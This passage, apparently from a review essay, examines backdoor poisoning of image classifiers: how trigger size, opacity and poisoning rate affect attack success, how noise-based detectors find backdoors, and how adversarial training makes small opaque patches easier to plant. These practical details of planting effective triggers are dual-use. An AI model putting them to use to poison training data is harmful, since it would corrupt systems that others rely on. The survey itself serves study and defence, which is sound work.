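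All three patches were small. A patch with sides 8% as long as the image's covers only 0.64% of the image, less than the 0.9% covered by the usual 3×3 square on CIFAR-10. Pang and colleagues mostly tested larger shares, and their single-pixel trigger was opaque. The studies also differed in their control over training. Abad and colleagues started from pretrained networks and, except in AlexNet, froze nearly everything but the final layer. A network with frozen layers can only reweight features it already computes, so it can't build a new detector for a patch. This probably explains some of the sensitivity to size, since a tiny patch may barely change those features. The AlexNet results give this explanation some support. The backdoor almost always failed when only the network's last layer could change, and began to work once the experimenters unfroze the whole classifier module.

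No single position or colour worked best in every case. A black patch in the corner of a black-bordered digit image was ineffective, as expected given that it barely changes the image, while a white one worked. On TinyImageNet, patches in the middle worked far better than patches in the corners. Abad and colleagues suggest this is because the objects in those photographs are less consistently centred.

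Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in almost every setting. The largest drop was about two points, for ResNet on TinyImageNet, and the losses grew with the poisoning rate. Covering the whole image gave triggers no advantage. At 2% poisoning, warping reached a success rate of at most 59%, compared with 99% for patches.

Recent studies of other tasks also find that the effect of size levels off or varies. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested red squares from 1 to 96 pixels a side on models that learn to act by imitation. The effect levelled off at about 5×5 pixels, whether 5% or 20% of the frames for one action were poisoned. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), every patch from 15×15 to 30×30 worked in all six positions. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt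 Tuning* (2025) found that larger triggers were generally better at making a detector mislabel objects, but every size tested always succeeded at making objects disappear.

A larger patch can be worse for the attacker. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) compared patches of 40×40, 50×50 and 60×60 pixels on a system that groups images without labels. The 40×40 patch did the least damage, but the attack didn't grow steadily stronger with size, possibly because a very large patch hides the content of the image. Performance on clean images stayed close to the clean model's at all three sizes.

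### Trigger intensity in training and in use

In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a trigger at one intensity and tested them with the same trigger at many intensities. Depending on the attack, intensity meant opacity, patch size, the amplitude of a wave pattern or the amount of distortion. They studied seven attacks, usually poisoning 5% of the training images.

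Networks trained on weak triggers usually responded to stronger ones as well, while networks trained on strong triggers tended to ignore weaker ones. A network trained on a square patch at 40% opacity responded 68% of the time when tested at that opacity and 97% of the time when the patch was fully opaque. A network trained at full opacity still responded 92% of the time at 70% opacity. No network trained at a single opacity worked across the whole range, and even the best one fell to 11%, about chance, at the opacity where it did worst. *A4O* (2025) likewise found that attack success falls as the trigger fades.

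These tests give evidence about where the decision boundary lies. Changing a patch's opacity moves the image along the straight line between its clean and fully triggered versions. If each image crosses the boundary only once, the success rate at a given opacity is roughly the share of images that have already crossed. A network trained on opaque patches that ignores faint ones therefore keeps a gap between its clean images and the backdoor region, as the simple ReLU example did. Training on fainter patches moves the crossing towards the clean image, as the geometric argument implies. Lin and colleagues didn't frame their results this way, and the test covers only the trigger's own direction. An adversary might find a closer boundary in another direction.

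Very faint triggers didn't produce a backdoor. When the opacity was the same in training and testing, the attack succeeded 95% of the time at 50% opacity, 12% at 30% and 10% at 20%. Pang and colleagues reached 72% at 20% opacity with an attacker who controlled training, so the threshold depends on the set-up. When an attack fails, the trigger doesn't guarantee a nearby decision boundary. An extremely faint trigger may leave an ordinarily trained network unchanged because the network hasn't learned it.

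Changing the mask size doesn't always have the same effect as changing the opacity. On larger photographs of faces, a network trained on a small patch often failed to respond to a much bigger one. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the limited overlap between the two patterns.

Clean accuracy fell by less than 2% at every training intensity, slightly more for weak triggers than for strong ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that a strong trigger is easier to learn and so interferes less with the original task. The difference in accuracy is slight evidence that weak triggers are harder to learn, but it doesn't show how close the inputs still classified correctly are to the decision boundary.

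### Moving the boundary with a few relabelled points

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, analyse how a few poisoned examples can enlarge the target class's region while clean accuracy barely falls. Their theorem concerns a network's features, the internal numbers that its last layer uses to choose a class. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average feature vectors of two classes. The ambiguous band between them contains every feature vector z for which

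|(z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ ε

These points lie in a narrow band around the plane halfway between the two averages, where there is little clean data. Suppose k training examples in the band carry the target label. According to the theorem, the trained network assigns all of the band to the target class except a share that shrinks exponentially with k, and clean accuracy falls by at most an amount proportional to the change in the network's weights.

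In the proof, each relabelled example pushes a point in the band towards the target class by μ on average, and by at most B in either direction. The chance that k examples together push it by less than kμ/2 is at most exp(−kμ²/8B²). Otherwise, the point changes class if kμ/2 is larger than the distance still to cover. Most clean images keep their class because the weights move by at most ρ, which lowers a clean image's margin by no more than 2Rρ, where R is the greatest possible length of a feature vector. Only images whose margin was already below 2Rρ can change class, and by assumption there are few of them.

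The proof also assumes that every relabelled example has an independent effect, that the average push is positive, and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction around a single minimum. The loss of a deep network doesn't have this shape, and Feng and colleagues describe the assumption as strong. The guarantee is also weak for the few poisoned examples they use. Since μ can't exceed B, the bound on the failure probability can't be lower than exp(−k/8). Poisoning 0.01% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images means five examples, so the bound is at least 54%. In the experiments, five to ten examples gave more than 95% success, so the theorem doesn't account for the size of the effect.

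Convolutional networks lost at most about two percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and often almost nothing, but they lost between two and eight points on TinyImageNet. Transformer networks lost at most 1.5 points on any dataset.

The trigger's size in pixels does not appear in the theorem. A faint pattern can move an image far in feature space, and the theorem does not limit how quickly features change when pixels do. Under its assumptions, clean images keep most of their margins in feature space, but it does not establish whether they stay as far from the boundary in pixel space.

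### Does the extra complexity reduce robustness?

If a small trigger forces a classifier to become more complex, the added complexity could make it fragile to other perturbations. This follows easily for the linear classifiers that Cinà and colleagues studied. New weights in the dark corner of a digit image make the weight vector longer without changing the margins of clean images, so those images end up closer to the decision boundary. If the new weights form a vector as long as the old one and at right angles to it, every clean image ends up 29% closer. Cinà and colleagues recorded the increase in weight length, but they didn't test the classifiers against other perturbations or measure distances to the boundary.

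The inference is much weaker for deep networks, where Cinà and colleagues use more neurons and longer training as proxies for complexity. Neither measures how steep the network is near clean images. A flexible network may also detect the patch without changing its behaviour elsewhere, as in the ReLU example. Light regularisation could also explain both vulnerabilities, because it lets a classifier learn backdoors quickly and may leave it steep even when the training data is clean. A comparison of rigid and flexible models could then show backdoors and fragility together even if the trigger caused none of the fragility.

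Clean accuracy doesn't measure how far images are from the decision boundary, since a network could halve that distance for every image and still classify all the same images correctly. Abad and colleagues mapped the image regions that most influenced each network's answer. On clean images, the maps for backdoored GoogLeNet, ResNet and VGG networks resembled those for clean networks. This suggests that the backdoor is inactive when the trigger is absent, but the maps don't measure distance to the boundary either.

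One of the defences that Pang and colleagues tested adds random noise to copies of an image and averages the network's predictions. It lowered a clean network's accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and that of backdoored networks by 0.3 to 0.6 points. This is indirect evidence that the backdoored networks were almost as stable as the clean one at that noise level. However, averaging can hide wrong answers on individual noisy copies, and the comparison didn't vary the size of the trigger. A direct test would train otherwise identical networks on triggers of different displacements until the attacks worked equally well, and then compare how much noise or adversarial perturbation each network could withstand.

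## Two experiments with random noise

Two studies tested backdoored networks with random noise and reached conclusions that sound opposite. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) found that a backdoor makes a network more sensitive to noise. *Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that a backdoored network's answers are steadier under noise when the trigger is present. Both studies added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ independently to every channel value. Most of the apparent conflict is explained by differences in which inputs they added noise to, how much they added and what they counted afterwards.

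### The titration score

A chemist titrates by adding a known solution to an unknown one, little by little, until a reaction reveals what the unknown one contains. Erichson and colleagues do something similar with noise. They raise σ step by step, and at each level they compute the share of noisy images that the network classifies with high confidence:

T = (number of noisy images whose highest class probability exceeds γ) / (number of noisy images)

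The threshold γ is 0.95 or 0.99. If 40 out of 100 noisy images get a top probability above 0.95, the score T at that threshold is 40%. Plotting T against the noise level σ gives the network's titration curve. The curve rises slowly for clean networks, because heavy noise seldom produces a confident answer, but it usually rises steeply towards 100% for backdoored ones.

The networks ranged from LeNet, a small early network for classifying the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, to WideResNet and PyramidNet, two larger relatives of ResNet. The larger networks classified CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. The trigger was either a 3×3 patch near the bottom-right corner or a watermark spread over the image. The table gives the scores in per cent at γ = 0.95, with a range where there were several backdoored networks.

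| Network and data | σ | Clean | 3×3 patch | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 11 | 66–97 | 100 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19 | 94–99.9 | 100 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4 | 96–99.9 | 100 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0 | 99–99.9 | no result |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3 | 44–99.9 | no result |

The backdoored networks score far higher in every row, but the gap depends on more than the trigger. The PyramidNet with target class 3 scored 44, while two others with the same patch but different target classes scored 99.9. Erichson and colleagues also chose each σ after seeing the curves, picking a level where clean and backdoored networks differed greatly, and each row has only one clean network. The table therefore shows that the score can separate these networks, but it is weaker evidence of how well a test fixed in advance would work on new ones.

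A clean network can also look suspicious if it is not fully trained. When Erichson and colleagues measured a clean ResNet-18 at several stages of training, its score rose with σ early on and became much less sensitive to σ later.

The noise in these tests was very strong. Image networks usually take channel values that run from 0 to 1, or from about −2 to 2 after standardisation. At σ = 10, the noise on a typical channel value is larger than either range, so no one could recognise the picture underneath. The total length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is about 554, more than a hundred times the largest displacement that a 3×3 patch can cause when values run from 0 to 1.

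The picture hardly affects the result either. Erichson and colleagues repeated the test with pure noise and got nearly identical scores. They used pure noise for every score in the table, so the scores compare how networks classify noise. A network could classify noise very confidently and still recognise a slightly grainy photograph.

### The target class as a sink

The titration score doesn't record which class the network predicts, so it could reach 100% even if the confident predictions were spread evenly over all ten classes. To see which class noisy images are pushed towards, Erichson and colleagues trained a network with class 0 as the backdoor's target, then took one image each from classes 1, 2 and 3. They raised σ from 0 to 10 and averaged the logits over 200 runs. In a clean network, the average logits hardly moved. In the backdoored network, they drifted towards the region of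 class 0. Erichson and colleagues call the target class a "sink" because it attracts the predictions for noisy images.

They also worked out what a first-order approximation predicts. Let Zₖ be the logit of class k, let gᵢ be its derivative with respect to channel value i, and let ηᵢ be noise with a standard deviation of 1. For small σ,

ΔZₖ ≈ σ Σ gᵢηᵢ

The average of this change is zero, and its variance is

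Var(ΔZₖ) ≈ σ² Σ gᵢ²

The logit's standard deviation is σ times the length of its gradient, as in the linear example with the patch, so a steeper logit fluctuates more. Erichson and colleagues measured the variance over 1,000 noise samples and found that the formula predicted it well for small σ.

Under this approximation, noise makes the logits fluctuate but doesn't change their averages. The averages did change in the backdoored network, which is why Erichson and colleagues call the sink "strictly a nonlinear effect". Symmetry leads to a similar conclusion about the predictions. Suppose a linear model receives noise strong enough to outweigh both the image and the model's constant terms. For every noise pattern that makes one class win, the opposite pattern is equally likely and makes that class lose, so no class can win more than half the time. A network that assigns nearly all noisy inputs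 to the target class must therefore be responding nonlinearly.

The earlier single-ReLU example shows how a sink can form without making clean images fragile. The unit responds only to a nearly white corner, so noise with σ = 0.1 practically never changes the answer for an image with a mid-grey corner. Noise with σ = 10 changes it about 40% of the time. The average margin falls from 5 to about −146, because upward noise in the corner switches the unit on and downward noise has no opposite effect. When the unit is on, it usually exceeds its threshold by a wide margin, so the network gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

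Erichson and colleagues found some direct evidence of steepness at the trigger's location. They added noise to images, computed the gradient of every logit at the noisy image, and recorded the largest value for each pixel. In a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the high values were in the 3×3 trigger patch in the corner. The slope bound predicts this kind of steep region, but they measured it at noisy images. The gradient at a clean image can be different, and in the ReLU example it is zero.

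### Larger triggers and stronger triggers

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 results count slightly against the idea that smaller triggers make networks more sensitive to noise. If they did, the networks with 3×3 patches should have had higher titration scores than those with watermarks. Instead, every network with a watermark scored 100, including the ResNets in which the watermark worked on only 82% to 85% of images, and the networks with patches scored between 66 and 99.9.

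The high scores for watermarks suggest that noise does more than imitate the trigger, perhaps because the target class's region has broadly expanded. If noise worked only by imitation, it should set off a watermark less often than a small patch. Noise with σ = 10 has a standard deviation of 10 in any single direction, including the trigger's. A 3×3 patch that changes all its channel values by 1 has an L2 length of 5.2, so noise pushes at least that far in the patch's direction about 30% of the time. A watermark that changes a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image's values by 1 has a length of about 28, and noise pushes at least that far in its direction only about 0.3% of the time.

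The comparison doesn't show how much size matters, because most scores are too close to 100 to differ much and the two triggers differ in shape as well as in size. On CIFAR-10, the networks with watermarks were also slightly less accurate on clean images. The ResNets with watermarks scored between 90.1% and 90.4%, compared with 91.3% for the clean ResNet. Those with patches lost at most about a quarter of a point. The watermark may have changed these networks more generally. The LeNets with watermarks lost no accuracy on MNIST.

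Changing the intensity of a patch (the amount the attacker adds to each of its channel values) didn't produce a steady trend either. In LeNet networks with target class 3, the titration score was 66 at an intensity of 0.5, 97 at 1.0 and 73 at 2.0. In the corresponding ResNets it was 98.5, 99.9 and 98.5. A higher score means a network is more sensitive to noise, so fainter triggers didn't always make networks more sensitive.

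Erichson and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images fixed and trained networks on a range of trigger intensities. Below a certain intensity, the trigger's success rate fell steeply until the backdoor failed altogether, and the titration score fell too. The score thus appears to show whether a network has learned a backdoor, but among triggers that work, it's a poor guide to trigger size.

### Steadier answers around triggered images

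Grosse and colleagues tested an idea they drew from *Neural Cleanse*. A triggered image of a dog still looks almost entirely like a dog, so it should lie close to the region the network assigns to dogs. If the backdoor is a narrow shortcut from that region to the target class, the decision boundary around the triggered image should be jagged, and adding random noise to the image should often change the network's prediction.

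To measure this, they make n noisy copies of an image x and record the share pₖ that the network assigns to each class k. They then compute the entropy of these shares:

W(x) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

W is zero if every copy gets the same label. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 if the copies split 90 to 10 between two classes, 0.69 if they split evenly between two, and 2.30 if they split evenly among ten. Grosse and colleagues call W the "wobbliness" of the network around x, and found that 250 copies were enough for a stable value.

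They tested a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In two settings, they poisoned 15% of the training data. The trigger moved every image to a single target class in the first setting and to the next class in a list in the second. In a third setting, they poisoned only about 250 of more than 50,000 training images, as an attacker might do if the victim could inspect the data. The triggers worked on about 99% of test images.

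The region around triggered images turned out to be smooth rather than jagged. On Fashion-MNIST, Grosse and colleagues compared 25 clean test images with the same images carrying the trigger. W was consistently low around the triggered images, especially at high σ, while noise changed the labels of clean images more often. They call this "backdoor smoothing". Triggers that worked more reliably also tended to have smoother surroundings. One plausible reason for the smoothing is that the attacker trains the network to give the same label to the trigger on thousands of different backgrounds, so the network learns to ignore the rest of the image, including any noise in it.

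Short training may have exaggerated the contrast on CIFAR-10. Grosse and colleagues trained those networks for only a few passes through the data, up to about 60% clean accuracy, to keep overfitting from affecting the measurement. At that stage, a network can barely tell many clean images apart, but it already recognises the trigger almost perfectly. Clean images may therefore have been unusually unstable, as the titration curves of the partly trained ResNet-18 also suggest. The Fashion-MNIST networks reached about 90% accuracy, so short training doesn't explain the whole finding.

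Grosse and colleagues used the trigger-inversion method from *Neural Cleanse* to search clean and backdoored networks for patterns that send many images to one class. Like planted triggers, the patterns they found had smooth surroundings, even in clean networks. An early version of the paper proposed W as a way to confirm suspected triggers, and statistical tests based on W distinguished planted triggers from unused patterns well. But the same tests classified every inverted pattern as a backdoor, including those from clean networks. In the final version, Grosse and colleagues accept that W may not be directly usable as a defence.

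They also tested universal adversarial perturbations, which make a network misclassify many images, though not necessarily into the same class. The tests generally didn't flag these as backdoors. Smooth surroundings may therefore be typical of patterns that make a network assign almost any image to the same class, whether or not anyone planted them.

### Why both findings can be true

The two teams examined different parts of the input space. Grosse and colleagues added noise to triggered images and found that the network's answers stayed stable. Erichson and colleagues added noise to clean images or used noise alone. A network can have a large, smooth region around its triggered images and still respond unusually to noise elsewhere.

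The experiments also used different strengths of noise. Grosse and colleagues worked with channel values between 0 and 1 and kept σ within the same range, with lower values for CIFAR-10, so their noise tests inputs near the original image. The titration scores in the table use σ between 4 and 100, which mostly replaces the image with noise.

The two measures can also lead to opposite interpretations of the same behaviour. If a backdoored network confidently assigned every noisy input to its target class, its titration score would be 100%, which Erichson and colleagues would interpret as sensitivity to noise, but its W would be zero, which Grosse and colleagues would interpret as perfect smoothness. Neither measure depends on whether the answer is correct. A confident correct answer raises the titration score as much as a confident wrong one, and W is zero whenever the network is consistently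 wrong.

If the sink is strong enough, W around a clean image in a backdoored network should first rise with σ, as noise moves the image across nearby decision boundaries, and then fall as the network assigns more of the noisy copies to the target class. The two studies cover different ranges of σ.

### When steadiness at the trigger makes clean images unstable

Backdoor smoothing can itself cause a sink if the trigger's displacement is small enough. Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, prove this as part of a method for detecting backdoors with a mathematical guarantee. Let r be the L2 distance between a clean image and its triggered copy. Suppose that when Gaussian noise of strength σ is added to the triggered image, the network still chooses the target class with probability π. This is a measure of trigger robustness. When the same kind of noise is added to the clean image, the probability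 of the target class is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(π) − r/σ )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ.

In the proof, the noisy copies of the two images form two clouds of the same shape, with their centres r apart. The network's target region contains a share π of the cloud around the triggered image. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that among all regions containing that share, the one that overlaps the clean image's cloud least lies on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the trigger's displacement. The formula gives this minimum overlap, so the network's target region must contain at least that much of the clean image's cloud. The proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture or training.

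The table gives the minimum share of noisy clean images that the network must assign to the target class. The values come from applying the formula to a trigger that survives noise 90% of the time.

| Trigger's L2 displacement | σ = 0.1 | σ = 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 88% |
| 0.75 | practically 0 | 73% |
| 5.2 (largest for a 3×3 colour patch) | practically 0 | 0.05% |

The linear example with a displacement of 0.1 meets this bound exactly. Its triggered image was half a standard deviation inside the target region, so π was 69%. With σ = 0.1, r/σ is 1, and the formula gives 31%, which is the share of clean images that crossed the boundary in that example.

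This theorem makes the small-trigger argument precise for random noise. A trigger makes clean images fragile if it both reliably survives noise of strength σ and has a displacement not much larger than σ. The displacement of the ordinary 3×3 patch is usually too large for the bound to be informative, even at σ = 1.14, which is larger than the full range of a channel value.

The theorem also implies that a clean image and its triggered copy can each keep their label under Gaussian noise in 99% of cases only if the trigger's displacement is at least 4.65σ, or about 0.47 at σ = 0.1. A trigger hidden in the last binary digit of each channel value of a CIFAR-10 image has a displacement of at most about 0.2, which is too small. Abad and colleagues' assumption that both images withstand most perturbations therefore requires a minimum displacement, although in high dimensions this minimum is small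 compared with the length of the noise.

### Testing the prediction on clean images

Xiang and colleagues turned the theorem into a detector. They take one clean image from each class, make 1,024 noisy copies of each, and record the share of copies that the network assigns to each class. They then average these shares across the images, and the largest average is the network's "local dominant probability". With ten classes, it would be 10% if every copy kept its image's label, and much higher if noise sent most copies to the backdoor's target class. The detector compares this number with those of clean networks trained on a small separate dataset.

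They tested triggers with an L2 displacement of at most 0.75. For each of four datasets, they trained 50 backdoored networks, keeping only those in which the trigger worked at least 90% of the time and clean accuracy fell by no more than 2%. At the best settings, the detector caught 98% of the backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, 100% on traffic signs and house numbers, and 72% on TinyImageNet. It wrongly flagged 0% to 10% of clean networks. The theorem guaranteed detection for 98% of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 40% of those on TinyImageNet.

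These results compare clean and backdoored networks on the same kind of input, noisy clean images. They support the view that a trigger with a small displacement can redirect the errors that noise causes. But the noise was again strong. For a further set of tests, Xiang and colleagues raised σ until clean networks labeled fewer than 10% of noisy copies correctly, about the level of chance with ten classes. This gave σ = 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 0.39 for house numbers. At that strength, the backdoor mainly changes which wrong answer the network gives, and it may have little effect on the number of wrong answers.

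Clean networks can have mild sinks too. On house numbers, their average local dominant probability was about 44%, compared with a theoretical minimum of 10%. It was about the same when the training data contained thousands of extra images of one class, so simple class imbalance doesn't seem to be the cause.

The tests also included three common triggers, with 20 backdoored networks per trigger on each of three datasets. The triggers were a 2×2 patch of noise, a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, and a whole-image noise pattern blended in at 10% opacity. The CIFAR-10 results show why displacement and mask size must be considered separately. The chessboard changed each value by at most 3/255, so its L2 displacement was at most 0.65, while the patch could reach 3.5 and the blend 5.5. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean networks, the detector found all the networks with the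 chessboard, 65% of those with the patch and 55% of those with the blend.

The trigger with the smallest mask was therefore not the easiest to find. The faint chessboard covered the whole image but changed it the least in L2 distance, the distance used in the theorem. Detection rates differed less on the other two datasets, where the detector found at least 90% of the networks with each trigger.

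### Triggers that noise destroys

The theorem doesn't apply to a small trigger that doesn't survive noise. The warping trigger *WaNet* is an example. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 networks with this trigger on traffic signs and 20 on house numbers. They classified each image by a majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies. Even at small σ, the attack success rate dropped quickly while clean accuracy hardly changed. The noise removed the warp's effect, and their detector couldn't find the backdoor.

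With *WaNet*, slight noise changed the labels of triggered images more readily than those of clean images, which counts against a general rule that triggered images have smoother surroundings. The result is also some evidence that a network can contain a subtle backdoor and still classify clean images well under slight noise, although majority voting can hide errors on individual noisy copies.

A triggered image can be stable under Gaussian noise and unstable under other disturbances. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested networks with five kinds of backdoor against 15 common image corruptions, each at five levels of severity. As severity increased, accuracy on clean images fell at a broadly similar rate under most corruptions, but the attack success rate on triggered images stayed high under some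 and collapsed under others.

Liu and colleagues use this unevenness to detect triggered images. They apply each corruption with increasing severity, record the level at which the network's answer changes, and calculate the standard deviation of these levels across corruptions. A large standard deviation suggests a trigger. The result shows that backdoor smoothing under Gaussian noise doesn't imply general stability, and that a trigger's robustness can vary greatly from one realistic disturbance to another.

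### Sinks in the last layers

In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) find a similar sink without adding noise to images. They feed random numbers directly into the network's head, the last block, which turns features into logits. Their detector, HTell, usually averages the resulting probabilities for each class and flags the network if one class's average is unusually high. Unlike the titration score, this measure identifies which class is the sink.

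On the main test set of 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, HTell found 99% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean networks. The backdoors came from many kinds of attack, including patches, blends and warps. The test itself takes about 13 milliseconds per network, but Yu and colleagues first had to use several hundred clean and backdoored networks to choose the noise distribution and threshold for each architecture.

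In their explanation, a trigger tends to shift the network's features in a direction that clean images hardly use. To turn this shift into a confident answer, training may increase the target class's weights or its constant term, which enlarges or distorts the target region. Random features are then more likely to land there. This could explain why patches and watermarks both produced high titration scores, since a trigger of any size must shift the features far enough to work.

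Starting from random noise doesn't guarantee a good detector. Yu and colleagues also tested four older methods that start from random noise and optimise it. On a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored networks, three of them found 7% to 35% of the backdoors and wrongly flagged 9% to 19% of clean networks. The fourth, BARBIE, found 88% but wrongly flagged 59%. They did not test titration analysis, so the results neither replicate nor refute the 2020 scores.

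Patch size made little difference to HTell. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues planted eight patches that varied in size, position and colour in five architectures, using CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. HTell found between 95% and 100% of the backdoors in every combination of architecture and dataset. The share of poisoned training images had a more visible effect. In three sizes of ResNet, HTell found all 48 backdoors when 10% of the images were poisoned and 43 when 1% were.

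## Trigger size under adversarial training

Researchers can test whether small triggers require a fragile network by making networks robust with adversarial training and seeing which triggers still work. Some small triggers work even in robust networks. Adversarial training blocks most faint triggers that cover the whole image, but it can make small opaque patches easier to plant, including patches of a single pixel.

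### Which triggers adversarial training should block

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each image that an adversary can make within a set budget. Gao and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of Σ max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)

Here θ stands for the network's weights and B(x) for all the versions of x within the budget. For each batch of images, PGD searches B(x) for versions with a high loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those versions. PGD also perturbs any poisoned images, because the defender doesn't know which images are poisoned.

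If a trigger's L∞ displacement r is at most the L∞ perturbation budget ε, the triggered image T(x) is one of the allowed perturbations of x, so the trigger fails wherever the network is robust. With dirty-label poisoning, the training goals also conflict, because T(x) should get the correct label as a perturbed clean image and the target label as a poisoned one. Clean images greatly outnumber poisoned ones, so ignoring the trigger usually gives the lower total loss.

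Some conflict remains until r exceeds 2ε, because the allowed versions of x and T(x) overlap. Above 2ε, a network can be robust at both images. With the common budget of ε = 8/255, this threshold is 16/255. A trigger hidden in the last bit of each pixel value is far below the threshold, while a white patch on a mid-grey corner changes each value by about half the range and is far above it.

The single-ReLU patch detector shows why a trigger that changes each pixel by a large amount survives adversarial training. In the original example, the detector switched when the corner's channel values summed to 26.5, so an adversary with a budget of 8/255 could disable the trigger by lowering the white patch's sum from 27 to 26.15. A detector that switches at 20 classifies both the white corner and the mid-grey one correctly under any perturbation within that budget.

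Manoj and Blum prove a more general result for a defender who knows a set of possible triggers and can find the classifier with the lowest worst-case training error over that set. Given enough data, the defender either obtains a classifier on which the trigger fails or sees an error high enough to reject the data as corrupted. They tested adversarial training on MNIST with an "X" as the trigger. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* reports that ordinary training produced a reliable backdoor even when the attacker poisoned only 5% of the data. With adversarial training, the attack success rate never exceeded 5%, and the worst-case training error rose from 9% to 41% as the poisoned share grew. The theorem doesn't cover triggers outside the defender's set, and an opaque patch is outside any ordinary L∞ budget.

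### Patches that become easier to plant

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) tested such patches in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. They trained pairs of networks on poisoned data, one normally and one adversarially. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The L∞ budget was 0.3 for MNIST, where values run from 0 to 1, and 8/255 for the other two datasets.

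The clean-label attack added a patch to the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images, all from the target class. In a dataset with ten classes, that is about half of the target class. In ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, half of one class is about 0.05% of the images. Clean labels make a trigger harder to plant, because a network can learn to recognise the poisoned images by their ordinary content and ignore the patch.

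The patch measured 3×3 pixels on the small images and 21×21 on ImageNet. Adversarial training raised the attack success rate from 17% to 67% on MNIST, from 64% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 4% to 65% on ImageNet. Weng and colleagues then shrank the patches, with these success rates in per cent:

| Dataset | Patch | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3×3 | 17.2 | 67.2 |
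| MNIST | 2×2 | 15.0 | 62.5 |
| MNIST | 1×1 | 12.2 | 57.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3×3 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2×2 | 47.1 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1×1 | 31.1 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet | 21×21 | 3.9 | 65.4 |
| ImageNet | 14×14 | 3.2 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet | 7×7 | 3.7 | 18.2 |

Adversarial training helped the attacker in every row, and a single-pixel trigger redirected more than half of the images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Smaller patches still worked less well than larger ones, most clearly on ImageNet. The L∞ budget can't explain this decline, because a single pixel can change by the full range, as can each pixel in a large patch. The decline looks more like what happens under ordinary training, where networks learn small triggers more slowly.

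Weng and colleagues found the same effect under many variations. Adversarial training raised the attack's success rate from 15% to 89% when only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, and from 31% to 95% when the patch was in a random corner. The effect also appeared with L2 perturbation budgets and with networks that had twice as many filters in each layer.

The effect also appeared with interval bound propagation, a training method that gives provable guarantees of robustness. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.4, the attack success rate rose from 36% to 92%. A patch that turns black pixels white has a displacement of 1, which is still more than twice that budget.

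### How robust the backdoored networks are

The most relevant finding for the small-trigger argument is a passing remark by Weng and colleagues that the adversarial robustness of their networks "does not vary much given different triggers". Those triggers ranged from one pixel to a watermark, so if smaller masks made networks more fragile, some difference should have appeared. But they don't report robustness for each trigger, even in their supplement, which breaks the results down by attack budget, norm and network size.

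The remark also matters little for the normally trained networks, because PGD fooled them on practically every image and their near-zero accuracy couldn't fall much further. Accuracy could fall more in the adversarially trained networks, which, with the standard patches, correctly classified 93% of attacked images on MNIST, 49% on CIFAR-10 and 18% on ImageNet.

Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, report the kind of figures that Weng and colleagues left out. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on clean data and, separately, on data poisoned with each of seven triggers, usually in 10% of the images. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under a PGD attack of up to 8/255. The table gives their results in per cent.

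| Trigger | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | Traffic signs: attack success | Traffic signs: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45.3 | – | 62.4 |
| Simple patch | 100 | 46.3 | 100 | 62.2 |
| Optimised patch | 100 | 46.5 | 100 | 59.0 |
| Clean-label patch | 100 | 47.3 | 70 | 62.1 |
| Stripes adapted to each image | 99.8 | 46.7 | 100 | 62.0 |
| Hello Kitty blend, 10% opacity | 3.4 | 46.2 | 14 | 62.5 |
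| Faint pattern specific to each image | 7.6 | 46.4 | 2.1 | 62.2 |
| Warp (*WaNet*) | 3.6 | 47.2 | 2.0 | 62.0 |

On CIFAR-10, the networks with working backdoors were at least as robust as the one trained on clean data. On traffic signs, robustness was 3.4 points lower with the optimised patch, but less than half a point lower with each of the other three working triggers. Zhao and Wressnegger don't report the spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

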